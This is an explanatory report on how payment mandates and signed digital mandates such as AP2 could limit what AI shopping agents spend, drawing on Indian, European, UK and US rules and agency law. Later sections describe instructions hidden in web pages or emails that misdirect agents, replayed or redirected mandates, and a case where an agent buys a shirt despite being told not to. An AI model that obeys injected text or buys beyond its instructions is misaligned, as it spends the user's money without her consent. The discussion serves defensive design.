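UPI AutoPay is a mandate for recurring payments to a named merchant. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued in April, sets the current rules for recurring payments by UPI, card and prepaid account. The customer registers the mandate with an extra security check and sets an end date. If the amount can vary, she also sets a maximum for each payment. Each payment above ₹15,000 (about $160) needs another check, but the threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. As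 in Australia, no other limit the customer has set applies to these payments.

The customer's bank must tell her the merchant, amount and time of each payment at least 24 hours beforehand, and she can refuse that payment without ending the mandate. Payments go through unless she objects, instead of waiting for her approval as they usually would. This is more convenient than approving each one, but it gives no protection to a customer who doesn't read her messages.

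The pocket money arrangement is UPI Circle, which NPCI introduced in August 2024 for people who still used cash because they did not manage money through their own account. An account holder can let up to five other people pay from her account. Under partial delegation, the other person starts each payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN, much as ChatGPT Wallet's users approve each purchase. Under full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to ₹5,000 each and ₹15,000 a month, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). On BHIM, NPCI's own app, the delegation can last up to five years, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*.

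UPI Circle does not fix the payee. A teenager given access to ₹15,000 of his father's money chooses where to spend it, so his authority is closer to a bank mandate with a very low limit. The father relies on that limit to keep any loss small, instead of controlling where the money goes.

In October 2025 NPCI opened UPI Circle to devices and software, including AI-based software, with the same two limits. Software may pay only merchants in India and may spend no more than ₹5,000 in total in the first 24 hours, according to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025). This gives an account holder who has been tricked into linking a fraudster's software a day to notice before the full allowance becomes available. But the monthly limit applies to each device or program, and an account holder may link five, so together they could spend ₹75,000 a month. The account holder's device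 and the one being linked must also be physically close together during linking, which suits a smartwatch better than an AI agent running in a distant data centre.

In *UPI on Internet of Things*, Dubey expects disputes over whether such payments matched the user's intent. NPCI has run into similar concerns with a larger plan, the Unified Agent Protocol, according to *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The protocol would let AI agents make small payments without approval for each one. It builds on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which sets money aside in the customer's account for several later payments. Banks currently limit the reserved amount to about $105 for up to 90 days, according to Apetrei's *India prepares agentic AI payments on UPI* (2026).

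NPCI planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry the evening before that it was postponing the launch. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), NPCI still needed the Reserve Bank's approval and expected to spend a few more months on user protection and on liability when agents go wrong.

### The terms side by side

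| Design | Who receives the money | Limit on each payment | Timing and end | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Direct Debit | Named biller | None in the mandate | Continues until someone ends it | Normally 10 working days' notice of changes; refund of errors, with no deadline |
| SEPA Core, mainly for consumers | Named biller | None required; payer can set one with her bank | Lapses 36 months after the last collection | Two weeks' notice unless agreed otherwise; refund on request for 8 weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised |
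| SEPA business-to-business | Named biller | None required | Lapses 36 months after the last collection | Bank checks the mandate first; no refund right |
| US preauthorised transfer | Named payee | Whatever the consumer authorised | Regular intervals | At least 10 days' notice if the amount varies |
| UK variable recurring payment | Named business | Set by the payer | Frequency and end date; total per period | Payer's bank refuses payments outside the limits |
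| UPI AutoPay | Named merchant | Set by the payer; extra check above ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for some payments | Validity period | 24 hours' notice, with a right to refuse |
| UPI Circle, full delegation | Chosen by the delegate | ₹5,000 | ₹15,000 a month; up to five years on BHIM | Account holder can see every payment |
| PayTo | Named business | Fixed amount or agreed maximum | Frequency, start and end dates | Payer accepts the terms in her bank's app |

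### Limits before payment and refunds after it

A cap works even if the customer doesn't check her statements. If a fraudster gets hold of a mandate with a £150 cap and tries to take £5,000, the bank refuses the payment, so there is no lost money to recover.

Caps do little to prevent smaller mistakes. If the gas company misreads the meter and collects £140 instead of £80, the payment is still within the cap, and lowering the cap to £100 would block the correct bill in January. A refund can correct the mistake, but only if the customer checks the bill against the meter and notices the error. Under SEPA rules she has only eight weeks to claim it, unless she never authorised the payment.

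The bank also has to recover the refund from the biller, which is easy when the biller is an established company. According to GoCardless, a British bank credits the customer as soon as it accepts a claim, and the system takes the money from the biller 14 working days later. The gas company will still be in business by then, and if the customer does owe the £140, it can add the amount to her next bill. Each side expects to deal with the other again, so neither has much to gain from cheating over one month's gas.

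Fast transfers weaken this arrangement. Variable recurring payments arrive almost instantly, as obconnect's *Commercial VRP & UKPI* notes, and a dishonest payee can move the money on within minutes. In ANZ's instructions for PayTo, a refund is a new payment from the business to the customer, which a fraudster won't send. The customer may still have a legal claim against her bank if she never authorised the payment, but the bank may be unable to recover the money from the fraudster.

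Goods create the opposite problem, because the seller can lose both the goods and the money. Under SEPA's consumer rules, a shopper can reclaim a payment eight weeks after the flour arrived, and the seller cannot contest it through the payment system. Adyen's *SEPA chargebacks* warns that the shopper may be refunded twice if the bank overlooks a refund the seller has already made. The gas company can recover a wrongly reclaimed payment through later bills, but a shop may never deal with a first-time customer again.

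AI agents could make this worse. SEPA payers can reclaim payments through online banking, so an agent with access to the account could take back the payment for an order it placed by mistake in seconds, leaving the mill unpaid for flour the bakery has already used. If agents did this often, sellers would probably stop accepting such mandates from customers who use agents. The owner should therefore decide herself whether to claim a refund.

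### Three mandates for the bakery

Suppose the bakery's bank offers mandates with caps, as PayTo does, and the owner writes one for each supplier. Each supplier may collect up to 800 dollars at a time. The mandates cannot share a total, so she has to divide the 5,000-dollar monthly limit among them. She gives the mill 3,200 dollars, the dairy wholesaler 1,200 and the packaging firm 600. If she had copied the 5,000-dollar limit into all three mandates, the suppliers could have collected 15,000 dollars in a month.

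The agent now orders goods and the suppliers collect the money, so the agent doesn't need the power to pay anyone. This arrangement prevents some of the most worrying losses. A fraudster who emails the agent a false account number for the mill gets nothing, because the agent cannot send money. The fourth seller with cheaper flour cannot collect money either. If the agent orders far too much in a month, the payments stop at the caps.

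The monthly caps alone might not stop the split flour order from the wedding season, so the owner could add a cap of 800 dollars a week. She should ask whether the bank applies the weekly cap to any seven consecutive days or to calendar weeks. If it uses calendar weeks, the mill could collect 790 dollars on Sunday and another 790 on Monday.

Capped mandates also reduce the risk from limits the supplier has never seen. In a PayTo agreement, the mill drafts the terms and so knows the cap. An order above it, such as 3,000 dollars of flour on credit, would give the mill a reason to telephone the owner before delivering. But the mill could argue that the cap restricted only how it collected the money, so the owner should also tell it the limit for orders. A SEPA payer who sets a cap privately with her bank gets less protection, because the mill may learn of the cap only when the collection fails,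 after the flour has arrived.

The mandates make her more dependent on the suppliers' honesty and bookkeeping. If the mill collects 700 dollars for flour still in its warehouse, the payment looks normal to the bank. Advance notice gives her a chance to object, but 10 working days is longer than the week between deliveries, so she and the mill would have to agree on a shorter period, perhaps two days. The notices should go to her own phone, because the agent may file them before she sees them if they go to the inbox it manages.

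These limits don't stop the agent from ordering the wrong flour. Suppose it buys 700 dollars of rye flour when the bakery needed white. The mill is on the list, the amount is within every cap, and the payment arrives on the agreed day. Seth raises a similar case, in which an AI agent buys a product that is cheaper but not the one the household normally uses. He also imagines a user who tells her agent to keep groceries below ₹2,000 a week and replenish the usual items. A bank can enforce the ₹2,000 limit, but it can't check whether the agent bought the usual items.

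Refund rights don't solve the problem either. The British Guarantee would not apply, because the mill delivered what the agent ordered and collected the correct price. Under SEPA's consumer rules the bakery could take back the 700 dollars, but it would still owe the mill if the order was binding, and the mill might refuse the next delivery. Under the business-to-business rules it could not reclaim the payment. A promise from the mill to take back unopened sacks would help the bakery more than any of these rights.

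### What the agent can no longer do

The agent also loses useful choices. It can tell the owner about the fourth seller's cheaper flour but cannot buy it. If the mill runs out of flour on a Friday, the agent cannot switch suppliers for the weekend, and the bakery may have to close. Nor can the agent move unspent money from one supplier to another. The bakery normally buys 700 dollars of flour a week, so five deliveries in one month come to 3,500 dollars, which is over the mill's limit. The bank will refuse the fifth payment even if half of the dairy's allowance is unspent.

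Price changes also make it hard to set a cap. If the price of flour rises by a fifth, the weekly order goes from 700 dollars to 840 and exceeds the cap, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The owner could set the cap at 1,000 dollars, but until the price rises, the agent can then overspend by 300 dollars a week. The more prices vary, the less useful a cap is for telling bad orders from normal ones.

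Mandates work best when the agent has little to choose. In June 2026 the Indian payments company Pine Labs launched a protocol that lets AI agents pay under a UPI mandate after the customer has authorised it once. The first service to use it, Gullak, sells digital gold and lets customers have an agent buy when the price reaches a target, according to *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. One gram of gold is much like another, so the agent's main decision is when to buy. Mandate rules designed for subscriptions could still cause problems, because where the Reserve Bank requires 24 hours' notice, the gold price may have moved before the payment goes through.

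The bakery could recover some flexibility by copying UPI Circle. The owner might keep the three mandates for regular supplies, reduce their limits by a total of 200 dollars a month, and give the agent a card with that amount to spend at any shop. The agent could then buy a few sacks of flour elsewhere when the mill runs out. It could also waste the money or lose it to a fraudster, but the owner would know in advance that the card could cost her at most 200 dollars a month.

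## Signed digital mandates for AI agents

A bank checking a payment mandate sees only the payee, the amount and the date, so it cannot tell whether a bakery's AI agent ordered white flour or rye. The mill that receives the order knows what is in it but not what the bakery's owner wanted. A signed digital mandate, which is a cryptographically signed record of what a user permits an AI agent to buy or pay, could fill this gap. The agent can show the mandate to the mill but cannot change it. Google announced one such design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

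### How a digital signature works

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The owner's phone keeps the private key secret, while anyone may have the public key. To sign a document, the phone computes the document's digest, which changes if anyone alters the text, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed that document, but cannot use the public key to sign anything.

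An ink signature looks much the same on every document, so a fraudster can copy it or add a zero to the cheque above it. A digital signature is calculated from the document's contents, so verification fails if somebody changes 700 dollars to 7,000.

The check shows which key signed but not whose key it is, so someone the mill trusts, such as a bank, has to vouch that the key belongs to the bakery's owner. The check also doesn't show who was holding the phone, so wallets usually ask for a fingerprint or face scan before they use the key.

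### Two mandates, each open or closed

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 of AP2, which has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the companies that handle the payment, so the card company doesn't need to see what the agent may buy.

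Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets out the user's constraints in advance, such as a list of merchants or a maximum amount. A closed mandate covers one order at one price. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves the closed mandates herself, as in ChatGPT Wallet. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, and the agent later signs closed mandates that must meet those constraints.

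An open mandate also contains the agent's public key. Only the agent has the matching private key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot buy anything with it. The public key identifies the agent, just as a power of attorney identifies the delegate by name.

Many descriptions of AP2 still use an older scheme with three mandates, called intent, cart and payment. Roughly, the intent mandate has become the open checkout mandate, and the cart mandate has become the closed checkout mandate.

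Besides the agent and the merchant, a purchase involves a credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which holds the card details and issues a payment token. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The user reads and approves the mandate on a screen that AP2 calls a trusted surface. One company may fill several of these roles. A language model may run the agent but not the trusted surface. Ordinary software must carry out every check, so nobody has to rely on a model's opinion about whether an order is within the limits.

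### A flour order while the owner is away

Suppose the mill charges 26 dollars for a 25-kilo sack of white bread flour. On Monday 7 December 2026 the owner tells her agent to buy 28 sacks if the total falls to 700 dollars or less by Friday. The agent drafts two open mandates and she approves them on her phone. On Wednesday the mill cuts its price to 24 dollars, and the agent signs two closed mandates. The main fields, under AP2's names, would look like this:

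| Mandate | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | `vct` (type and version) | `mandate.checkout.open.1` |
| | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The mill, with its website |
| | `checkout.line_items` | Item `WBF-25`, "White bread flour, 25 kg"; quantity 28 |
| | `cnf` | The agent's public key |
| | `exp` (expiry) | 1797008400, which is 17:00 UTC on Friday 11 December |
| Open payment | `vct` | `mandate.payment.open.1` |
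| | `payment.amount_range` | Maximum 70000 (in cents), USD |
| | `payment.allowed_payees` | The mill |
| | `payment.reference` | Digest of the open checkout mandate |
| | `cnf` and `exp` | As above |
| Closed checkout | `vct` | `mandate.checkout.1` |
| | `checkout_jwt` | The mill's signed order: 28 sacks at 24 dollars, total 672 dollars |
| | `checkout_hash` | Digest of that order |
| Closed payment | `vct` | `mandate.payment.1` |
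| | `transaction_id` | The same digest of the order |
| | `payee` | The mill |
| | `payment_amount` | 67200, USD |
| | `payment_instrument` | The bakery's card |

The purchase then goes through three sets of checks:

1. The agent sends both payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, and checks that the key in the open mandate is the one that signed the closed mandate. It also confirms that the mill is an allowed payee and that 672 dollars is within the maximum. It then issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may make the same checks.
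2. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the mill. The mill confirms that the digest matches its latest order, that it is on the list of merchants, and that the basket contains 28 sacks of the permitted flour. It then starts the payment.
3. The mill's payment processor confirms that the token is for this order and takes the money.

The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent and the wallet, and the mill signs a checkout receipt with an order number. Each receipt contains the digest of the corresponding closed mandate, so anyone who later settles a dispute can match the two. If a check fails, the receipt contains an error code instead. One code means that the mill or the wallet could not evaluate a constraint, and the agent can then ask the owner to approve the final basket herself.

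An order for rye flour would fail at the mill, because the product code for rye is not in the mandate. The mill also doesn't see the 700-dollar maximum before it sets its price, so it cannot raise the price to match the maximum. If the mill processes its own payments, it will find out afterwards that she would have paid 28 dollars more.

Keeping the maximum secret from the mill has the usual legal disadvantage of a private limit. If the agent also emailed the mill a 3,000-dollar order on credit, the mill would have found no warning in the checkout mandate. These checks would not apply either, since they cover only purchases made through the protocol.

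### How the constraints work in practice

Leaving a constraint out of an AP2 mandate gives the agent more authority, whereas leaving a line blank on the American power-of-attorney form withholds authority. A payment mandate with no maximum amount or budget, for example, does not cap the price. But if a mandate contains a constraint that the wallet does not recognise, the check fails, which blocks the purchase.

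The basket must contain exactly the product quantity in the mandate, so the owner cannot permit "up to 28 sacks" or spread the 28 sacks over several orders. Payment mandates are more flexible and can allow repeated purchases at a set frequency, up to a total budget. If the frequency is weekly, the wallet should refuse the second of three 790-dollar orders placed in the same week.

The owner approves a product by its title, but the mill compares only the product codes. If the agent drafts a mandate with the title "White bread flour" but the code for rye, she approves white flour and the rye passes every later check. The screen could prevent this by looking up the code in the mill's catalogue, but AP2 does not require it to.

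Confusion over units could cause a larger error. The documentation defines the amount range in cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget. If one program writes a $5,000 budget as 500000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the agent gets a budget of $500,000. Developers will probably find this mistake in testing, but until the documentation is clearer, a wallet should show the owner how it has interpreted the limit.

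### Still a draft

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, so that the protocol does not depend on one company's platform, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance reports that version 0.2, released at the same time, added purchases without the user present. Two of the alliance's working groups have taken up the work. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the group on delegation to agents at its launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to the alliance.

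The payments group is also working from Verifiable Intent, a design by Mastercard and Google. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how the parties communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it to one another.

Neither is a finished standard. In September 2026 the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the basic tasks were still to be done, including creating a way for merchants and banks to verify an agent's authority. The demonstration agents that accompany AP2 use mock payment providers, so developers can try it without moving any money.

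The card industry may end up with more than one format. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published its own draft framework for comment. It would let payment companies, before, during and after a purchase, register and retrieve a record of what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A US Senate bill from July 2026 would direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent, as Aashis Luitel reports in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

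### Who signs and whom the merchant must trust

AP2 permits two ways of signing an open mandate. The owner can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer that the merchant trusts, or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after she has approved the terms on its screen. The documentation's sample open mandates use the second method, which is simpler. But if the owner later denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose agent made it.

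*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the technology behind website logins. An identity provider, such as the company behind a "log in with" button, confirms the user's identity with a signed token, and a separate token describes the agent. The user signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets the agent's permissions and an expiry time. A merchant that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens.

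South and colleagues cover any online task, including purchases, and consider plain-language permissions too unreliable to use alone. They suggest that a language model translate an instruction such as "allow the agent to read the project files but not the accounts" into precise rules. The user reviews these rules before they take effect and has to catch any mistranslation.

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, is more concerned about the operator, the company that runs the agent. The user signs a receipt that lists the permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and a digest of the operator's instructions to the agent. Before the agent starts, the receipt goes into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. Up to 15 checks precede each action. If the operator has since rewritten its instructions, perhaps to favour a supplier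 that pays it commission, their digest no longer matches the one in the receipt and the action fails. Unlike AP2, the protocol forbids any action that is not listed as permitted.

However, the agent's own software runs these checks, so the comparison works only if that software receives the instructions the agent is really following. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires on 15 December 2026.

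| Design | Who signs the authority | What the signature fixes | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, or the agent's provider after she approves | Constraints on the purchase and payment; the agent's key | The issuer of her credential or the agent's provider; the approval screen |
| South and colleagues | The user | Her identity and the agent's; permissions; expiry | The identity provider |
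| Nelson | The user | Permitted and forbidden actions; time window; the operator's instructions | The log, its time-stamping service and the software that runs the checks |

### Valid mandates used twice or in the wrong place

A copy of a digital document works as well as the original, so a valid mandate can be presented more than once. This can happen without theft, because software often resends a request when it gets no reply, and debugging records can contain usable copies.

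To study this problem, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay simulated agents that sent mandates to a mock merchant (*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, February 2026). They compared a baseline that checked only the signature and expiry time with a verifier that made two further checks. The verifier accepted each mandate's unique number only once, and it compared the actual request with a signed digest of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, a step known as context binding.

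The simulated attacks resubmitted a mandate for the same purchase, reused it for a different task or merchant, or redirected it. The baseline stopped none of them, and the full verifier stopped all. The verifier rejected no honest requests in a run of 5,000. The single-use number alone stopped repeats of the same purchase but not reuse elsewhere, while context binding alone did the reverse. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

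The scores of 0 and 100 percent follow almost directly from the design, because the baseline had no check that could detect a repeat. They don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a real wallet. The more useful findings are that the two checks detect different kinds of misuse and that both add little overhead.

The study also predates version 0.2 of AP2, which addresses much of the redirection problem. A closed payment mandate now names the payee and contains the digest of one order, so the mill's 672-dollar mandate cannot be used at another shop. Version 0.2 does less to prevent repeated purchases. It forbids the agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until the agent has a receipt rejecting the first. Wallets, card networks and processors may refuse overlapping purchases but do not have to.

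### Two orders at the same moment

Two different purchases can also exceed a limit together, even if each would fit within it alone. Suppose the owner has approved a payment mandate with a monthly budget of 5,000 dollars, and the agent has spent 4,300. One process is ordering flour and another is ordering milk, and each sends the wallet a 650-dollar purchase at the same moment.

| Step | Flour order | Milk order | Total spent |
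|---|---|---|---|
| Read the balance | 700 dollars left | 700 dollars left | 4,300 dollars |
| Compare | 650 is less than 700, so approve | 650 is less than 700, so approve | 4,300 dollars |
| Pay | 650 dollars | 650 dollars | 5,600 dollars |

The agent has spent 1,300 dollars when only 700 was available, which is 600 over the limit. Both mandates have valid signatures, and each comparison was correct when the wallet made it. The error may not show in the records. If each process adds 650 to the 4,300 it read earlier and saves the result, the wallet will show total spending of 4,950 dollars.

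AP2 requires the wallet to compare each purchase with the budget and add it to the total after approval, but does not require it to do both in one step. The remedy is to reserve the money, as Blackburn and colleagues' system does. The wallet checks the balance and deducts 650 dollars in a single operation that no other process can interrupt, so the milk order fails. If the mill cannot deliver, the wallet returns the money to the budget. However, each AP2 budget belongs to a single mandate, so a reservation in one wallet does not reduce the budget of a mandate the owner has signed with another wallet.

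Reservation does not stop a repeated payment that fits within the budget. Suppose the agent pays the packaging firm 300 dollars, loses its connection before the reply arrives, and sends the same payment again. If the wallet has 700 dollars left, that is enough to reserve 300 both times. A single-use credential, which is a payment token that works only once and for one order, would stop the second charge. It would not have stopped the flour and milk orders, because each had its own token, so the wallet needs both reservation and single-use credentials.

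The agent might instead ask the packaging firm for a new order after losing the connection. That order would have a new digest and a new token, so neither safeguard would detect the repeat. AP2's rule about waiting for a rejection receipt is meant for this case. If the receipt never arrives, the bakery may run short of boxes until somebody telephones, which is better than paying for them twice. But the rule, read literally, would also block next week's order under a mandate for weekly purchases, because a successful purchase never produces a rejection.

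The rule also depends on the agent, which may be the source of the problem. AP2 suggests putting ordinary software between the model and its private key, so that the software can refuse to sign a second purchase whatever the model requests.

### When text misleads the agent

Instructions hidden in product pages, reviews or emails can misdirect an agent. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every language model as a possible attacker and try to limit the damage.

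How well this works depends on how narrow the mandate is. In the flour purchase, if somebody misleads the agent after Monday, it can still buy only 28 sacks of the specified flour from the mill, for at most 700 dollars. It might pay 25 dollars a sack when it could have waited for 24, or not buy at all. If the mandate instead set a 5,000-dollar budget and three permitted suppliers but no list of products, the agent could spend the whole budget on cake boxes the bakery doesn't need.

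The constraints give less protection if the agent reads the misleading text before drafting the mandate. It could then propose an extra supplier or a higher maximum, and the owner would have to notice this on the approval screen. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. Nelson would let the user list the sources the agent may take instructions from, so that she could include herself but exclude web pages. That depends on software correctly labelling the source of each instruction, which is difficult once a model has combined text from several places.

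### What a valid signature proves

If the flour purchase passes every check, the mandates and receipts establish these facts:

- Someone able to use the owner's key, or the provider's key, signed these exact constraints.
- Nobody has changed the constraints since then.
- The key named in the open mandates signed the closed ones.
- The order that the mill signed meets every constraint in the mandates.

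This is strong evidence, and better than an emailed order. The mill can use the open payment mandate to disprove a claim by the owner that she set a limit of 600 dollars, and she can use the mill's own signed order to show that a charge of 750 is wrong. But a signature alone does not show whether the owner has withdrawn a mandate or whether it has already been used, so the wallet has to keep records of which mandates have been used.

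A signature also cannot show that she read the screen, understood it or had the mental capacity to agree. It cannot show that the agent understood her, either. If she asked for flour for her rye loaves, and she approved a mandate that the agent had drafted for white flour, the later checks would enforce the mistake and reject an order for the rye flour she wanted. The mandates contain no evidence that the bakery needed flour, so the signatures could all be valid even if the agent had misread 70 kilos in the storeroom as 7.

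AP2's documentation sometimes claims more than this, presenting signed mandates as "proof of intent" and as the answer to agents that invent facts or misinterpret requests. A later passage describes them more cautiously as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. They are reliable evidence of what the user saw only if the approval screen displayed the mandate correctly. AP2 leaves the card networks to decide who bears a loss.

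In an example from Fortune, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task. The agent may have used a still-valid permission that the user granted weeks earlier. An open AP2 mandate for shirts under 30 dollars could cause the same problem, because the later instruction not to buy would exist only in the conversation with the agent.

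Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that the user approves and other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might allow 15 minutes of searching but forbid the agent to buy anything or pass the authority to buy to another agent. The retailer could then refuse any order the agent placed. But the user would have to approve a new set of limits for every task.

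## Revocation, expiry and the principal who can no longer supervise

The agent in the shirt example could buy because a permission the user had granted weeks earlier was still valid. People grant a permission when they need something done, and have less reason to think about it afterwards. Ending one also takes several steps. If a father no longer wants his daughter to manage his money, he has to withdraw her authority, and both she and his bank have to learn that he has done so. These steps may happen days apart, and she may go on making payments in between.

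### Between the decision and the bank

Suppose the father signs a revocation on Monday. On Tuesday his daughter pays a roofer 900 dollars from his account. His letters announcing the revocation reach her on Wednesday and the bank on Friday. Section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, NCCUSL's model law, protects both her and the bank, because a revocation does not affect anyone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it. The payment therefore still binds the father.

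On Thursday the daughter knows that her authority has ended, but withdraws 2,000 dollars for herself anyway. The Act no longer protects her, so her father can claim the money back, but it still protects the bank, which does not find out until Friday. The American Law Institute's Restatement has a similar rule for delegates in general. Revocation ends actual authority once the delegate has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the delegate has permission.

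These tests can give different results. Suppose a neighbour tells the roofer that father and daughter have fallen out over money. The roofer doesn't actually know of a revocation, so the Act may still protect him if he is honest. Under the Restatement, a court might decide that a reasonable roofer would have telephoned the father.

The father should therefore tell the bank no later than he tells his daughter. Taking the document back from her would achieve little, since a photocopy normally has the same effect as the original. Signing a new power of attorney in favour of his son would not help either, because the old one stays in force unless the new one expressly revokes it. NCCUSL chose this rule to prevent people from accidentally cancelling a broad power when they give someone else a small task, such as signing the papers for an out-of-town house sale. Similarly, if a bakery owner approves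 a new mandate of 500 dollars a month for her software agent but forgets to revoke the old one for 5,000, the agent can use both.

She also needs to notify her suppliers when she uninstalls the AI agent, because she told them it would order for the bakery. Otherwise, they can reasonably go on believing it has authority to do so, and a copy still running on an old laptop could probably bind her to another order.

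### Expiry, disuse and stop-payment orders

A letter from the principal is only one way to end authority:

| What ends it | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's notice | When the delegate or third party learns of it | The principal must be able to act and must know whom to tell |
| Court order | When the court limits, suspends or ends the power | Somebody has to apply |
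| Principal's death | When the delegate or third party learns of it | Payments continue until somebody reports the death |
| Expiry date | On that date | The job may be unfinished |
| Completion of purpose | When the job is done | Outsiders may not know that it is done |
| Disuse, under SEPA rules | 36 months after the last collection | Regular collections keep the mandate alive |
| Stop-payment order | Before the next payment, if the consumer gives enough notice | The debt remains |

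An expiry date avoids the problem of the father's letters, because the daughter and the bank can both read it in advance. But an American power of attorney needs no expiry date, and age alone does not end it. A bank may rely on a ten-year-old power of attorney unless it knows that the power has ended.

Under European Payments Council rules, a direct debit mandate lapses after 36 months without a collection. This removes a mandate for a gym that closed years ago, but not one for a forgotten membership that the gym still charges every month, because each collection restarts the 36 months. A similar rule for AI agents would remove idle permissions but not those that a faulty agent was using.

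The payer is supposed to cancel a SEPA mandate with the company that collects the payments. According to Digiteal's *SEPA Direct Debit mandates*, some banks let customers cancel at the bank instead, and the company then finds out only when it next tries to collect. Cancelling at the bank stops further collections immediately, but the company may keep supplying the payer until it finds out.

Regulation E (eCFR, *Preauthorized transfers*) lets American consumers stop a regular payment by telling their bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before it is due. For a gym payment due on Friday 18 December 2026, the last day to do this is Tuesday 15 December. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days, and an oral order lapses if the confirmation doesn't arrive. A customer who forgets to send it may see the payments start again in January.

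If a customer withdraws her authorisation for a gym's recurring debit altogether, the bank must block all future payments once it knows she has done so. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* adds that the bank may not wait for the gym to stop collecting, but may ask her to prove within 14 days that she has told the gym.

Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under the Restatement, a delegate loses actual authority when she should reasonably conclude from changed circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A bakery's human buyer who hears that a wedding is off should therefore stop ordering flour for the cake. An AI agent doing the same job would have to notice the cancellation email and connect it to the flour order.

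### The bank's position after a death

A bank cannot know that a customer has died until somebody tells it. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that American states have enacted with variations, therefore lets the bank keep paying until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405*, even a bank that knows may, for ten days after the death, pay cheques the customer wrote on or before the day he died, unless someone who claims an interest in the account orders it to stop. So a plumber who received a 200-dollar cheque on Monday can usually cash it even if the customer died on Tuesday, instead of claiming the money from his estate.

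Loss of capacity is harder to establish. Under the same section, the bank's authority continues until the bank knows that a court has declared the customer incompetent, so a relative's warning is not enough to end it. This rule means clerks don't have to diagnose dementia, but a customer whose family never goes to court may remain exposed for years.

The Code has similar rules for bank transfers, set out in West Virginia Legislature's *Cancellation and amendment of payment order*. A customer can cancel a transfer if her message gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. After that, she needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation. Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, she must also show that it was unauthorised or that she made a certain kind of mistake, such as paying twice, paying the wrong person or paying too much.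 A duplicate 300-dollar transfer to the packaging firm might qualify, but a correct payment for flour that the owner regrets buying would not.

### Why durable powers outlast the principal's capacity

Agency traditionally ended when the principal lost mental capacity, because a delegate acts in the principal's place and under the principal's control. If a father could no longer sell his house himself, he could not sell it through his daughter either. The rule also gave him some protection, since he could no longer check what she was doing or dismiss her.

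When a power of attorney ended with the principal's incapacity, the family had to ask a court to appoint a guardian to pay his bills. An earlier uniform act offered a cheaper alternative by letting people sign a power of attorney that expressly survived incapacity. The 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act makes this the default, so a power of attorney is durable unless it expressly ends with incapacity. NCCUSL assumed that most people would prefer this to the risk of guardianship. The Act's definition of incapacity also covers people who are missing, in prison or stuck abroad, so an agent with a durable power can pay a missing person's mortgage.

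The drawback is that the daughter's authority continues when her father, the person best placed to object, no longer can. He may be unable to read a bank statement, question a payment or sign a revocation. NCCUSL said it included minimum duties in the Act because it expected delegates to act at times when the principal could not monitor them.

The Act also makes it harder for someone else to revoke the father's power of attorney. Under the earlier act, a conservator, whom a court appoints to manage an incapacitated person's property, could revoke it as the father could. The 2006 Act leaves that decision to the court. This respects the father's choice of delegate and discourages relatives from seeking guardianship just to get control of his money. The daughter must account to the conservator, but if the conservator finds something suspicious, he has to go back to court, and she keeps her access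 to the accounts in the meantime. The drafters trusted divorcing spouses less, so a husband's authority over his wife's money ends when either of them files for divorce, unless her power of attorney says otherwise.

### When the AI agent's user is ill, absent or dead

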